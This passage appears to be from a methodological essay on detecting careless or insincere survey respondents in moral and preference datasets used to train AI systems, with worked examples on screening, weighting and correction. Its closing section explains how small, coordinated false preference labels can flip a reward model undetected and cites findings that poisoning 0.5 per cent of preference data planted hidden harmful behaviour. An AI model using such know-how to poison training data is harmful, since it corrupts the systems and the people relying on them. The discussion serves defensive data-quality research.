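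Part of the difference between the two experiments probably comes from what people were rating. The conscripts in Goldammer and colleagues' experiment all rated the same man, whose script was meant to make him seem outgoing and reliable, so careful answers were bound to be similar. Careful answers differ when people describe themselves, and they also differ when people make moral judgments, so a person's distance from the average moral judgment is weaker evidence of how carefully they answered.

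Moral datasets may also lack the related questions that these methods need. In *Learning to Pay Attention*, Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis (2026) tried to detect inattentive people in nine datasets without any examples of known carelessness. Success depended more on the survey's design than on the model's sophistication. Even simple linear models worked reliably when surveys had groups of overlapping questions. PRISM has little such overlap because people chose their own topics and rated different responses.

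### Repeated and opposite questions

A researcher can ask the same question twice and compare the answers. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) excluded survey respondents whose answers to repeated questions differed by two or more points on more than two occasions. This rule and a check using impossible claims left 307 of 339 respondents.

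The rule is reasonable for questions about one's own personality. On difficult moral questions, it would also remove sincere people who are unsure, like many of those who judged the same kidney dilemmas in ten sessions or gave inconsistent ratings in PRISM. Repeating only easy questions avoids this, but someone who skims can answer those consistently too.

Asking people about two opposite proposals is a stricter test. *Surviving the screens* (Blatte and Schaffner, 2026) used the Cooperative Election Study, a large American academic survey that YouGov runs. YouGov had already removed people who rushed, skipped too many questions, gave the same answer too often or wrote nonsense. The survey asked whether people supported always allowing abortion as a matter of choice and whether they supported making it illegal in all circumstances. It also asked about two opposite proposals on policing, one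 to have 10 per cent more police and one to have 10 per cent fewer.

About 2 per cent of respondents supported both sides on both subjects, and another 7 to 8 per cent did so on one. Those who contradicted themselves twice finished the survey much faster and were less likely to return for a second one. Blatte and Schaffner estimate that the two pairs would catch between 44 and 75 per cent of inattentive people. The lower figure is for people who answer at random. They have a one in four chance of agreeing with both halves of a pair, and so a 44 per cent chance (1 − 0.75²) of doing so at least once.

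So few people barely changed the national results, but they had a larger effect on results for small groups. Of the 839 people who said they were transgender in 2022, 29 per cent contradicted themselves at least once. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 59 percentage points among all members of this group who reported voting in 2020, and by 69 points among those who never contradicted themselves.

The method adapts well to moral questions. A survey could ask whether it is always wrong to lie to a patient and, later, whether it is sometimes right. Someone who agrees with both has contradicted themselves, whatever the correct view of lying is. But the method won't catch a joker whose outrageous answers are consistent, or a program that follows fixed instructions.

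### Explanations and follow-up questions

A written explanation can reveal problems that ticked boxes alone would not. In the bleach study, one person who said they had gargled soapy water explained that their mother had washed their mouth out for swearing. This person had missed the point of the question and was not joking or clicking at random.

*Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection?* (2026) excluded 30 people whose explanations were missing, contained only a couple of words or did not match the option they had ticked. This rule catches people who have no idea what they chose, but it can also remove careful people who write little, and a chatbot can produce a fluent explanation for any choice. Even a good explanation does not prove that the person had a settled view, as Wu's experiment with swapped responses showed.

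*Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which presents a dataset of harm ratings for AI-generated images, describes a slower procedure that protects unusual opinions better. The team included five plainly harmless items as attention checks and flagged people who failed them or gave many inconsistent ratings. A reviewer then read each flagged person's answers and comments before deciding whether to discard them. The reviewer could keep an odd pattern of ratings if the person's comments were thoughtful or there was a reasonable explanation for the inconsistencies. But a reviewer may find an explanation more reasonable when they share the opinion behind it.

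Researchers also ask people whether they answered honestly. Schroeders and colleagues give the example "I put forth my best effort in responding to this survey". An admission of carelessness is useful because people have little reason to invent one, but a claim of honesty is much weaker evidence, since someone who answered as a joke can lie again and a paid worker may fear losing the fee.

A follow-up about a particular answer is more informative. When Litman and colleagues asked 12 people about their "yes" answers on cleaning products, nine said they had not meant to give them. In a 2021 experiment, Blatte and Schaffner asked people who had just supported both raising and cutting police spending by $10 billion a year whether they meant to support both. Forty-seven per cent said no and 53 per cent said yes. Some of those who said yes were probably still agreeing with whatever was on the screen.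 This reminder of their answers did not make people more careful. A few pages later, 33 per cent of those who had seen it contradicted themselves about abortion, compared with 35 per cent of those who had not.

### Agreement with other respondents

Teams that build AI datasets often judge respondents by how well they agree with one another. One common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two people for what chance would produce:

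κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The analyst averages each person's kappa with everyone else and distrusts the people with the lowest averages.

MACE, a statistical model from 2013, assumes that every question has one true answer. Each respondent gives the true answer with probability θ and otherwise follows a personal habit, such as always saying "no". MACE estimates the true answers and the values of θ that best explain the data. A person with a low θ is a suspected "spammer", the usual term for someone who submits worthless answers.

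CrowdTruth, a framework that grew out of work by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, scores each person by multiplying their agreement with other people by their agreement with the combined answer. Items that divide many people count for less, but as *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) points out, the result still favours people who agree with others. In that study, removing low scorers from two datasets about offensive language raised nearly all the measures of agreement. Removing people who disagree will raise agreement whether or not they were careless, so the rise does not show that the data improved.

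On contested moral questions, workers who click at random can get higher agreement scores than workers who honestly dissent. Suppose 70 per cent of people take one side on a series of questions and 30 per cent consistently take the other. A member of the majority will agree with a randomly chosen person 70 per cent of the time, a member of the minority 30 per cent, and someone who flips a coin 50 per cent. A worker who submits answers from a chatbot that shares the majority view will also score 70 per cent, and so look as reliable as an honest member of the majority.

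Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested kappa, MACE and CrowdTruth on data that included real spammers. Of the 22 datasets they considered, only two were available and still included the answers of people the original researchers had identified as spammers. One was DICES-350, in which 123 people, 19 of them spammers, rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers, about their experiences of the work.

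In the Mechanical Turk survey, no method at any cutoff classified more people correctly than removing nobody did, so at least half of the people each method removed were always honest. In DICES-350, kappa and MACE did somewhat better than removing nobody, but only when they removed few people, ideally 2 to 4 per cent. Beyond about 5 per cent, all the methods moved the average ratings further from those of the honest respondents. CrowdTruth also reduced the variety of opinion the most.

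The spammers' answer patterns explain much of this. Most spammers looked just like honest respondents. The few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, whereas many detection methods are built on the assumption that spammers are erratic. Someone who always gives the most common answer agrees with many other respondents, so they are hard to catch by looking for disagreement. The test is also limited because the original researchers had identified the spammers with other quality checks, which could have missed careful jokers and wrongly flagged some honest people.

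In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tried to separate dissent from spam by changing MACE's main assumption to allow a different true answer for each group of respondents. People who disagree with the majority but agree with their own group can then still count as reliable. In a test on 150 simulated respondents, about a fifth of whom belonged to a minority, the model's estimates of respondents' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with their true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE. It also recovered most of the minority's answers, whereas the older methods recovered fewer of them as the two groups disagreed more.

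However, the simulated spammers clicked at random, unlike the real ones that Fleisig and colleagues studied. The model also requires data on each person's group, which jokers and fraudsters often lie about. Someone who dissents from their own group, such as a religious person with unusual views on euthanasia, will still look unreliable.

### What each method catches

The last column shows whether a method can count against people because of the opinions they hold.

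| Method | Finds best | Often misses | Penalises unusual opinions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention check | Careless reading | Jokers, exaggeration, capable AI | No |
| Impossible claim | Yes-saying and joking | People who always say "no" | No |
| Response time | Rushing | Slow or distracted carelessness | No |
| Run of identical answers | Clicking down a column | Random clicking | Sometimes |
| Distance from typical answers | Random clicking | Midpoint answers and repeated patterns | Yes |
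| Repeated question | Random clicking | Consistent jokers, fixed AI answers | No, but it penalises uncertainty |
| Opposite statements | Yes-saying and skimming | People who reject both; consistent jokers | No |
| Written explanation | Misreading and empty answers | Fluent AI text | Depends on the reviewer |
| Question about honesty | Slips that people will admit | Anyone who keeps lying | No |
| Agreement with others | Some erratic respondents | Anyone who gives the common answer | Yes |

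### Why most of the people flagged may be honest

Even a fairly accurate check can flag more people wrongly than rightly, because far more people usually give sound answers than contaminated ones. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 respondents give contaminated answers, and a check flags 300 of them along with 475 of the other 9,500. It has caught 60 per cent of the contaminated group and wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of the rest, which is within the range that Goldammer and colleagues found. Yet only 300 of the 775 people it flagged, or 39 per cent, gave contaminated answers.

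If the researchers remove everyone flagged, 200 contaminated respondents remain among 9,225, so the contaminated share falls from 5 to 2.2 per cent. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which 475 honest people are also removed. Suppose 300 of the honest respondents hold an unusual moral view. If the check were equally likely to flag any honest person, it would flag about 15 of this group. If it flags 90, the group's share of the honest answers falls from 3.2 to 2.3 per cent.

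The damage may not show in the final figure. Suppose the contaminated respondents choose at random between two options, so that half of them also express the unusual view, and the check catches the same proportion of them. Before screening, 550 of 10,000 people express the view, or 5.5 per cent. Afterwards, 310 of 9,225 do, or 3.4 per cent, which is very close to the true 3.2 per cent. But 100 of those 310 answers are still false, and the check has removed 90 people who really held the view. A developer who wanted to learn how such people reason, or to train a model on their other answers, would have a much worse sample than they would expect from the percentage.

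The share of flagged people who really are contaminated depends heavily on how common contamination is:

share correctly flagged = *hc* / [*hc* + *f*(1 − *c*)]

Here *c* is the contamination share, *h* is the proportion of contaminated respondents the check catches, and *f* is the proportion of honest respondents it wrongly flags. If 30 per cent of respondents were contaminated, 84 per cent of the check's flags would be correct, but if 1 per cent were contaminated, the same check would be correct in only 11 per cent of its flags. A check that works well on a poor crowdsourcing sample may therefore do more harm than good on a carefully recruited panel.

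The result can be worse with real people than in the example. In Schroeders and colleagues' experiment, 81 per cent of the best model's flags were wrong when a tenth of the sample was careless. In a typical test sample of 180 people, it would have flagged about 11 of the 18 careless people and about 47 of the other 162.

Flagging only people who fail two checks reduces false flags if the checks' errors are unrelated. Two independent checks like the one in the example would together flag 180 contaminated respondents and only about 24 honest ones, so 88 per cent of the flags would be correct. But 320 contaminated respondents would remain instead of 200. Two checks that both depend on agreement with the majority would help much less, because they would tend to flag the same dissenters.

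### Disagreement as information

Aroyo and Welty questioned whether disagreement is a defect. They studied relation extraction, the task of identifying how a sentence connects two things. According to *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), their work showed how researchers could use disagreement to improve the data. Discarding the minority answer hides the cause of a disagreement, which may be a careless person, an ambiguous sentence, or answer options that fit the sentence badly.

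Inel, Draws and Aroyo later applied the argument to more subjective questions in *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023). They warn that a majority vote can eliminate correct answers that only a few people give. Low agreement can mean that a question is subjective, the instructions are poor or the respondents are unsuitable, and the agreement score alone does not show which. They recommend collecting the same data again, with similar or different respondents, to see whether the same disagreements recur. Random clicks will not repeat the same dissent on the same items, but an organised campaign or respondents using the same popular chatbot could.

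Low overall agreement can conceal strong agreement within groups. In a dataset described in *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), agreement among all respondents was poor, with a kappa of 0.25, but many demographic groups agreed strongly among themselves and differed from the majority. Although the analysis was preliminary, it suggests that random clicking was not widespread, since that would have lowered agreement within the groups too.

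The argument for screening is that contaminated answers can look just like dissent. If researchers had kept every answer in the bleach surveys out of respect for unusual behaviour, they would have wrongly estimated that millions of people drank bleach. Screening can also protect minorities by removing answers wrongly attributed to them. Transgender respondents in the Cooperative Election Study seemed more favourable to Trump than they probably were because so many careless answers were counted in their group.

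Neither argument settles what to do with a single unusual answer to a moral question. Researchers cannot check such an answer against official records the way Li and Alvarez checked votes. *DICES Dataset* (2023) acknowledges the problem and calls for more work on telling sincere disagreement from the effects of mistakes and badly designed tasks.

The safest evidence therefore comes from how a person answered rather than what they concluded. Word associations, factual questions about a neutral passage, impossible claims, response times and habits such as always clicking on the left involve no moral opinion. Pairs of opposite statements test whether a person's answers are logically consistent. Asking people to rate a plainly harmful request is a riskier check. The right rating seems obvious, but someone who sincerely believes that words alone cannot do harm would fail.

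Checks that ignore moral content can still remove some groups more than others. In Orange County, people with less education and people who were not white failed attention checks more often. If these groups' moral views differ from other people's, removing everyone who fails will change the result.

Someone who answers insincerely but carefully can pass nearly all of these checks. A visitor to the Moral Machine who reads every dilemma, takes a normal amount of time and, as a joke, always chooses to run over the elderly is attentive, logical and consistent. On these checks, they look more reliable than a sincere visitor who struggles with the choices and changes their mind.

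## Removing, weighting and correcting

Suppose 1,000 people say whether a chatbot should help a user secretly track a partner's phone, and 160 of them fail an attention check. The researchers can delete those 160 people's answers, give doubtful answers less weight, or keep every answer and adjust the final figure. Whichever they choose, they have to assume something about people whose real views they don't know.

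### What deletion estimates

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 respondents are engaged, and 5 per cent of those 800 answer "yes". The other 200 click at random. The check has five options, so about 40 of the 200 pass by luck.

| People counted | Number | "Yes" answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 140 | 14% |
| Those who passed the check | 840 | 60 | 7.1% |
| Engaged people only | 800 | 40 | 5% |

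Deletion removes most of the error here but not all of it. The framework that Tyler and colleagues developed for disengaged respondents also allows for the lucky guesses. An appendix by Westwood and colleagues sets out a version in which engaged people always pass the check and disengaged people pass with a known probability β, so that

share engaged = (share who pass − β) / (1 − β)

In the example, this is (0.84 − 0.2)/0.8, or 80 per cent. The method also assumes that disengaged people who pass the check answer the main question the same way as those who fail, half of whom said "yes". Subtracting the disengaged people's contribution leaves (0.14 − 0.2 × 0.5)/0.8, which recovers the 5 per cent. To make these assumptions more plausible, researchers should shuffle the options in the check, so that someone who always clicks the first one passes only by chance.

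The 5 per cent figure is for engaged people, who may not be typical of the population. Atsusaka and Stevenson note that deleting inattentive respondents gives an unbiased estimate for everyone only if attention is unrelated to what is being measured, which they consider a strong assumption in most situations. The assumption failed for turnout in Orange County, where inattentive people were less likely to have voted. Researchers can weight the remaining respondents to restore the original mix of ages and education levels, but this works only if careful and careless people of the same age and education hold the same views. Li (2022) concludes that keeping everyone and ignoring attentiveness also gives a biased picture of political attitudes and behaviour.

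Deleting answers makes more sense when they come from a program or a second account, because no one's opinion is lost, than when they come from a careless person, who belongs to the population and might have a view worth counting. When fraudsters have filled a quota, as they did in the British survey of churchgoing, deleting their answers leaves too few people in that group, so each remaining member's answers need more weight.

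### Bounds on the missing views

Instead of assuming that careless people think like everyone else, researchers can work out how much their views could matter. If a share *d* of respondents is disengaged and a share *e* of the engaged say "yes", the population share lies between

(1 − *d*)*e* and (1 − *d*)*e* + *d*

The lower limit assumes that none of the disengaged would say "yes" if they thought about the question, and the upper limit assumes that all of them would. In the phone-tracking example, the range is 4 to 24 per cent, which rules out a majority but is too wide to show whether the view is rare or fairly common. With the same *d* of 20 per cent, a majority among engaged people guarantees a majority of the population only if it exceeds 62.5 per cent.

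The range narrows if the researchers can justify a cap on the share of disengaged respondents who would approve of the tracking on reflection. With a cap of 20 per cent, the upper end of the range falls from 24 to 8 per cent.

Westwood and colleagues did this in a December 2021 draft of their article on political violence. Among engaged respondents, the 95 per cent confidence interval for support for a politically motivated murder was 1.3 to 3.4 per cent. It widened to between 0.5 and 24 per cent when they allowed any level of support among the disengaged. When they capped that support at 20 per cent, roughly the median of earlier estimates, the interval was 0.5 to 6.3 per cent. The narrower interval depends on the cap, which came from surveys that the team believed had exaggerated support, so it is a generous limit for murder. A contested moral question may have no comparable figure to use.

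Getting careless respondents to pay attention would give better evidence than a cap. In their November survey, Westwood and colleagues told a random half of respondents that they had completed the last page very quickly, whether or not they had, and offered them $1 for high-quality answers. The share who passed the engagement test rose by about 6 percentage points, and the share who called the murder justified fell by 4.

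Both estimates are imprecise, and the second is too large to come only from people whom the warning made attentive. Their approval would have had to fall by 68 percentage points, but only about 30 per cent of disengaged people had approved in the first place. The warning may also have made people who would have passed anyway more careful, or chance may have inflated the effect. Still, the direction of the change suggests that many careless approvals would disappear with more thought.

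In a 2023 presentation, Tyler and colleagues described bounds that are valid no matter how well an attention check works. They applied their methods to extreme anti-democratic attitudes and found that, despite alarming headline figures, the data were consistent with effectively nobody holding such attitudes. A range that includes zero is a reason to doubt the headline figure, but some people may still hold these views.

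All these bounds assume that a disengaged person would have a view if they paid attention. Someone with no opinion about phone tracking might read the question carefully and still not have one. Bounds also give a range for a percentage, not a cleaned set of answers that a developer can train a model on.

### When the question changes who pays attention

Experiments that compare two versions of a question have another problem, because more people may stop paying attention to one version than to the other. *Bounding Causal Effects in Survey Experiments with Noncompliance or Inattention* (Tyler, 2025) reanalyses an experiment on support for expropriating corporate landlords. Some respondents read about landlords buying homes as investments, while others read about the health benefits of broccoli. Support was 69 per cent in the first group and 60 per cent in the second, but 74 per cent of the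 first group passed a four-option check on what they had read, compared with 78 per cent of the second.

Deleting everyone who failed the attention check would therefore leave two groups made up of slightly different kinds of people. Tyler instead calculates bounds on the effect among people who would have paid attention whichever text they were given. If inattentive people guess correctly a quarter of the time, about 65 per cent of the landlord group and 71 per cent of the broccoli group were attentive. If we also assume that nobody found the landlord text easier to attend to than the broccoli one, and that people guess equally well whatever their opinion, the bounds would be about 8 percentage points apart. That gap is nearly as large as the original difference in support, even before allowing for chance.

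A developer who tests whether a longer explanation changes people's judgments of a chatbot could face the same problem, since longer texts may lose more readers.

### How the Dawid–Skene algorithm weights respondents

Researchers can also keep every respondent but give more weight to those who seem reliable. The classic method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to estimate how often each person made mistakes in compiling patient records when nobody had the true answers. Their algorithm works like this:

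1. Make a first guess at the true answer to each question, for example by using the share of respondents who gave each answer.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and estimate each respondent's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each true answer, giving more weight to accurate respondents.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

In the table, five people judge whether four acts are acceptable. They agree about the first two and split three to two on the others. To keep the arithmetic short, the example assumes that each person has a single accuracy rate and that both answers are equally likely in advance.

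| Act | Respondents 1, 2 and 3 | Respondents 4 and 5 | First guess that it is acceptable | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Acceptable | Acceptable | 100% | 99.7% |
| B | Wrong | Wrong | 0% | 0.3% |
| C | Acceptable | Wrong | 60% | 92% |
| D | Acceptable | Wrong | 60% | 92% |

A respondent's accuracy is the average probability that their answers were right. This is (1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.6)/4, or 80 per cent, for each of the first three people, and (1 + 1 + 0.4 + 0.4)/4, or 70 per cent, for each of the other two. If act C is acceptable, the probability of their five answers is 0.8³ × 0.3² = 0.0461. If the act is wrong, the probability is 0.2³ × 0.7² = 0.0039. The chance that act C is acceptable is therefore 0.0461/(0.0461 + 0.0039), or 92 per cent.

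After a second round, the algorithm assigns a probability of over 99.9 per cent to the majority's answer, even though the respondents split only three to two on a moral question. The estimated accuracy of respondents 4 and 5, who disagreed with the majority, has fallen to 54 per cent. Their estimated accuracy eventually settles at 50 per cent, the same as for someone who answers by flipping a coin.

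If these two people had dissented on three acts out of four, their estimated accuracy would have fallen below 50 per cent. The algorithm would then have counted their condemnation of an act as evidence that it was acceptable.

The full version estimates a separate error rate for each true answer, which helps when people have consistent habits. Its estimates would show that respondents 4 and 5 always recognise a wrong act but also condemn two thirds of the acceptable ones. This helps correct for a doctor who diagnoses a disease too often, because the patient either has the disease or does not. On a moral question, it counts strictness as an error merely because most people are more lenient.

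The method also assumes that respondents make their mistakes independently. If the first three respondents were accounts submitting answers from the same chatbot, the method would rate them as highly accurate and discount the two real people's answers.

### Crowd-BT and moral minorities

Crowd-BT, a model from 2013, extends the idea to choices between two options. It combines Bradley–Terry scores with a reliability η for each respondent. If the scores imply that a reliable person would choose A over B with probability *P*, then

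P(respondent chooses A) = η*P* + (1 − η)(1 − *P*)

Someone with a reliability (η) of 1 tends to choose the higher-scored option, someone with an η of 0.5 chooses at random, and someone with an η of 0 tends to choose the lower-scored option. The analyst estimates the scores and reliabilities together, so people whose choices fit the common ranking have more influence on it.

Suppose that 70 per cent of respondents always prefer a frank response about drugs to a cautious one, while the other 30 per cent always prefer the cautious response. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives the frank response a lead of 0.85, which reproduces the 70–30 split. Crowd-BT can fit the data perfectly by making the lead very large and giving the majority an η of 1 and the minority an η of 0. It then treats each vote for caution as a reversed vote for frankness. In practice, limits on the size of the scores make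 this result less extreme, but the model still rates the minority as unreliable.

The reverse solution, in which cautious responses are far ahead and the majority always chooses the opposite of what it should, fits equally well. The choices alone cannot show which group is reliable, so an analyst has to either assume that most people are reliable or start from the majority view.

Crowd-BT could correctly identify someone who, as a joke, always chooses to run over the young in the Moral Machine, and reverse that person's answers. But it would do the same to someone who sincerely thought the old should come first. Basing the weights on checks without moral content would be safer.

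### Correcting for answers that change

Clayton and colleagues proposed a correction that does not require deciding which respondents are reliable. Researchers repeat an early question at the end of the survey with the positions of its two options swapped, then calculate the share of people who give the same answer both times, called the intra-respondent reliability (IRR).

The correction assumes that each person has a fixed preference but records the opposite choice with probability τ, the swapping error. Two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, so

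IRR = (1 − τ)² + τ²

and therefore

τ = (1 − √(1 − 2(1 − IRR))) / 2

The corrected results are

corrected share = (observed share − τ) / (1 − 2τ)

corrected AMCE = observed AMCE / (1 − 2τ)

An IRR of 75 per cent gives a τ of about 0.146, which corrects an observed share of 60 per cent to (0.60 − 0.146)/0.707, or 64 per cent. The correction always moves a share away from 50 per cent and an AMCE away from zero.

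In the eight experiments that Clayton and colleagues repeated, the IRR averaged 77 per cent and ranged from 73.0 to 80.7. None of the 9,472 participants across all their surveys reported noticing a repeated question, so people were probably not just remembering their first answer. The new AMCEs closely matched the published ones, with a median correlation of 0.9 within each study. A finding can therefore replicate well even though respondents contradict themselves almost a quarter of the time, because the same error shrinks the effect in both the original and the replication.

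Nobody has measured the IRR for the Moral Machine. As an illustration, correcting for an IRR of 75 per cent would raise its effect for age from 0.49 to about 0.69. The highest and lowest IRRs in the eight experiments would give 0.63 and 0.72 respectively.

Existing data may be enough to estimate roughly how often people would answer a repeated question the same way. Clayton and colleagues compared pairs of questions that the same person had answered. Answers matched more often when fewer features differed between the questions, so the team extended this trend to the point where nothing differed. In all eight studies, the result was close to the rate they found by repeating a question. An analyst could try this on whole Moral Machine sessions, but most of the dilemmas in a session test different contrasts, so few pairs would be nearly identical.

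The correction matters most for comparisons between groups. The IRR hardly varied with the features of the options, but it was often lower among younger, non-white and male respondents. Suppose the AMCE for sparing the young is 0.40 among younger respondents, whose IRR is 70 per cent, and 0.45 among older respondents, whose IRR is 85 per cent. The corrected figures are 0.63 and 0.54, so the younger group has the stronger preference.

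Clayton and colleagues found that the correction reversed about 5 per cent of the group differences they checked. One published study had reported that Republicans were more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who worked as house cleaners, but after the correction Democrats were more opposed.

Developers can also reduce the error by asking simpler questions. When people took the same survey twice, about a week apart, 79.5 per cent of their choices between political candidates matched, compared with 87 to 97 per cent of their answers to ordinary questions about party and policy. But simple questions do not show how people weigh one consideration against another, and researchers often use dilemmas to find that out.

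### One agreement rate, several explanations

Clayton and colleagues allow error rates to differ between people, as long as the differences are unrelated to their preferences. Calculating τ from an average agreement rate also requires everyone to make errors about equally often.

If half the respondents to a survey flip a coin every time and the other half never make a mistake, the IRR is 75 per cent, because the coin flippers agree with themselves half the time and the others always do. The formula gives a τ of 0.146, but the true average error is 0.25. It would therefore correct an observed share of 60 per cent to 64 per cent, although the share among careful respondents is 70 per cent. The correction is too small when a minority of careless people causes most of the error.

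This also makes the Moral Machine figure of 0.69 less certain than the calculation suggests. If half its visitors had flipped coins, the corrected effect would be 0.98, meaning that the other half almost always spared the young. That is hard to believe, but the true figure could still be above 0.69 if a smaller group flipped coins. Calculating separate rates for different groups helps only if the careless people are concentrated in some of them.

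People may also change their answers because their preferences are weak. In their appendix, Clayton and colleagues discuss probability matching, in which someone who leans 60 per cent towards an option chooses it 60 per cent of the time. If everyone did this, the observed share would be 60 per cent, the IRR 52 per cent and the corrected share 100 per cent. A developer who read the corrected share as a unanimous moral judgment would be right that everyone leans the same way, but would miss how uncertain they all were.

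Clayton and colleagues say researchers should not use the correction if people's preferences really vary from moment to moment and people always report them accurately. They think this is unlikely in most such experiments, because the stakes are low and the choices are hard. It is a more serious possibility for moral dilemmas, since some people in the kidney studies may have sincerely changed their minds.

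### False answers that stay the same

A joker who always runs over the fit characters gives the same answer whenever a dilemma is repeated. So do a person who always chooses one side to steer the result and a program with fixed instructions. These answers raise the IRR and make the data look more reliable.

Clayton and colleagues consider an extreme version, in which everyone deliberately gives the opposite of their real preference. The IRR would be 100 per cent and τ would be zero, as if everyone had answered honestly. They dismiss this because research on how people answer surveys gives little reason to expect it. That is reasonable for most surveys, but less so for a public game that people play in front of an audience, or for a vote on the rules of a widely used chatbot.

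The correction can increase the error when a few jokers answer consistently and many sincere people do not. Suppose 900 sincere visitors, with an IRR of 75 per cent, are evenly split between saving fit and unfit people, and 100 jokers always kill the fit. The observed share who save the fit is 45 per cent, 5 percentage points below the true share, and the overall IRR is 77.5 per cent. The correction lowers the share to 43 per cent, almost 2 points further from the truth.

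Researchers who suspect that some respondents are joking can compare results with and without those respondents' answers, as in Robinson-Cimpian's sensitivity analysis. Aggregation rules based on the median limit the influence of people who exaggerate, and researchers don't have to identify those people.

### Measuring carelessness with a known answer

A question with a known answer can show how many people are answering at random, even when the survey conceals what each person thinks. Crosswise questions, like the one about bribery in Costa Rica, ask people only whether exactly one of two statements is true, or whether both or neither are. To correct the results, Atsusaka and Stevenson use an "anchor" question of the same form. It pairs a statement that should be true of nobody, about having bribed someone to reach the top of an organ transplant list, with one about having a best friend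 born in January, February or March.

If everyone answers carefully, about 75 per cent should choose "both or neither", because neither statement is true for most people. If everyone answers at random, 50 per cent should. The share of careful respondents is therefore

γ = (share choosing "both or neither" − 0.5) / 0.25

If 70 per cent choose it, γ is 0.8, so a fifth of respondents are answering at random. The researchers can then correct their estimate for the sensitive question. In the bribery example, 65 per cent chose "both or neither", and the uncorrected formula gave an estimate of 20 per cent willing to pay a bribe. Random answers from a fifth of people would account for 10 of those 65 points, leaving 55 from the careful 80 per cent. So 68.75 per cent of careful people chose "both or neither", and the estimated share willing to pay a bribe falls to 12.5 per cent.

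The correction has three requirements:

- Careless people choose each answer equally often, which researchers can arrange by shuffling the options.
- The same share of people answer carelessly on both questions.
- Neither question affects answers to the other.

Atsusaka and Stevenson report simulations in which the estimate stayed accurate even when people with the sensitive trait were more likely to answer at random. But a random answer contains no information about the person who gave it, so the 12.5 per cent estimate can apply only to the careful respondents. The bounds for the whole population would be 10 and 30 per cent.

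Older surveys have no anchor question, but researchers can still test how much careless answering the surveys' conclusions could withstand. Atsusaka and Stevenson did this for 49 published estimates from 21 studies. Many of the apparent differences between crosswise and direct questions remained statistically significant only if fewer than 20 per cent of respondents had answered at random.

The same approach could work for ordinary moral questions if researchers added a question that nobody could sincerely answer "yes" to and used it to estimate the share of random answers. The added question would have to be as demanding as the moral question, because the surveys on political violence suggest that people answer at random more often when a question needs more thought. An easy question would miss much of the carelessness on a difficult dilemma.

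## What reaches the trained model

Some contaminated answers will get past any screen or correction and into the training data. The harm they do depends partly on how many there are, but more on whether they are all biased in the same direction.

### Errors spread evenly

Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer response A to response B, but one recorded choice in ten is the opposite of what the respondent meant. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, describe this situation with a simple formula. If *p* is the true share who prefer A and ε is the reversal rate (the same quantity as the swapping error τ), then

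observed share = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

In the example, A's share of the recorded choices is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74 per cent. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices learns 74 per cent instead of 80, and the gap between the two scores shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05. But A still ranks first, as it will whenever fewer than half the choices are reversed.

The order also stays the same when there are many responses. Standard preference learning ranks them by their Borda counts, and if every comparison is equally likely to be reversed, all the counts move towards one half by the same factor. This assumes unlimited comparisons. With a limited number, the smaller gaps between counts are harder to tell from chance, so the developer needs more data. For the noise-resistant method that Chowdhury and colleagues propose, the amount needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the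 share of comparisons reversed. The developer needs about 1.6 times as many comparisons when 10 per cent are reversed, and 25 times as many when 40 per cent are.

### False answers about one topic

Suppose that 200 of a developer's 10,000 comparisons are about illegal drugs, and that 80 per cent of sincere respondents prefer a frank answer to a cautious one. Suppose also that 100 of the 200 choices are false and all favour the cautious answer, perhaps because the respondents belong to a campaign or all used the same chatbot. The frank answer wins 80 of the 100 sincere choices but only 80 of the 200 overall, so the reward model learns to score cautious answers higher.

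The false answers make up 1 per cent of the dataset. If they had been spread across all topics, they would have lowered an 80 per cent preference only to about 79 per cent, even if all of them had opposed the majority.

The developer could easily miss the reversal. Suppose the reward model correctly predicts 80 per cent of sincere choices on every other topic but only 20 per cent on drugs. Its overall accuracy falls only from 80 to 78.8 per cent. If the test data contain the same false answers, the measured accuracy is 79.6 per cent, because agreeing with a false answer counts as correct. To find the problem, the developer would need a separate accuracy figure for each topic, preferably based on answers from different people.

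Deliberate corruption can work with even fewer answers. *SAFER* (2025) cites research in which corrupting 0.5 per cent of the preference data was enough to plant harmful hidden behaviour in a model, and reversing 0.3 per cent of the labels was enough to manipulate one.

Some training methods also give exaggerated answers extra weight. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one that multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3 depending on how strongly the respondent preferred the chosen response. Under such a rule, one respondent who falsely reports a strong preference can offset three who sincerely report a slight one.

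### Why hard optimisation enlarges a small error

When a developer trains a chatbot against a reward model, the best solution in theory gives each response a probability of

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β)

where *r* is the reward model's score, and π₀ and β are the original chatbot and the limit on drift, as in direct preference optimisation. The smaller β is, the harder the developer is optimising.

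In the drugs example, the cautious answer scores about 0.41 higher than the frank one. Suppose these are the only two possible answers and the chatbot initially gives each half the time. With a β of 1, it ends up giving the cautious answer 60 per cent of the time. With a β of 0.1, the score difference counts ten times as much, and the figure is 98 per cent. If every rater had been sincere, their judgments would have split 80 to 20 in favour of the frank answer rather than 40 to 60 against it, and optimisation with a β of 0.1 would have made the chatbot frank almost every time.

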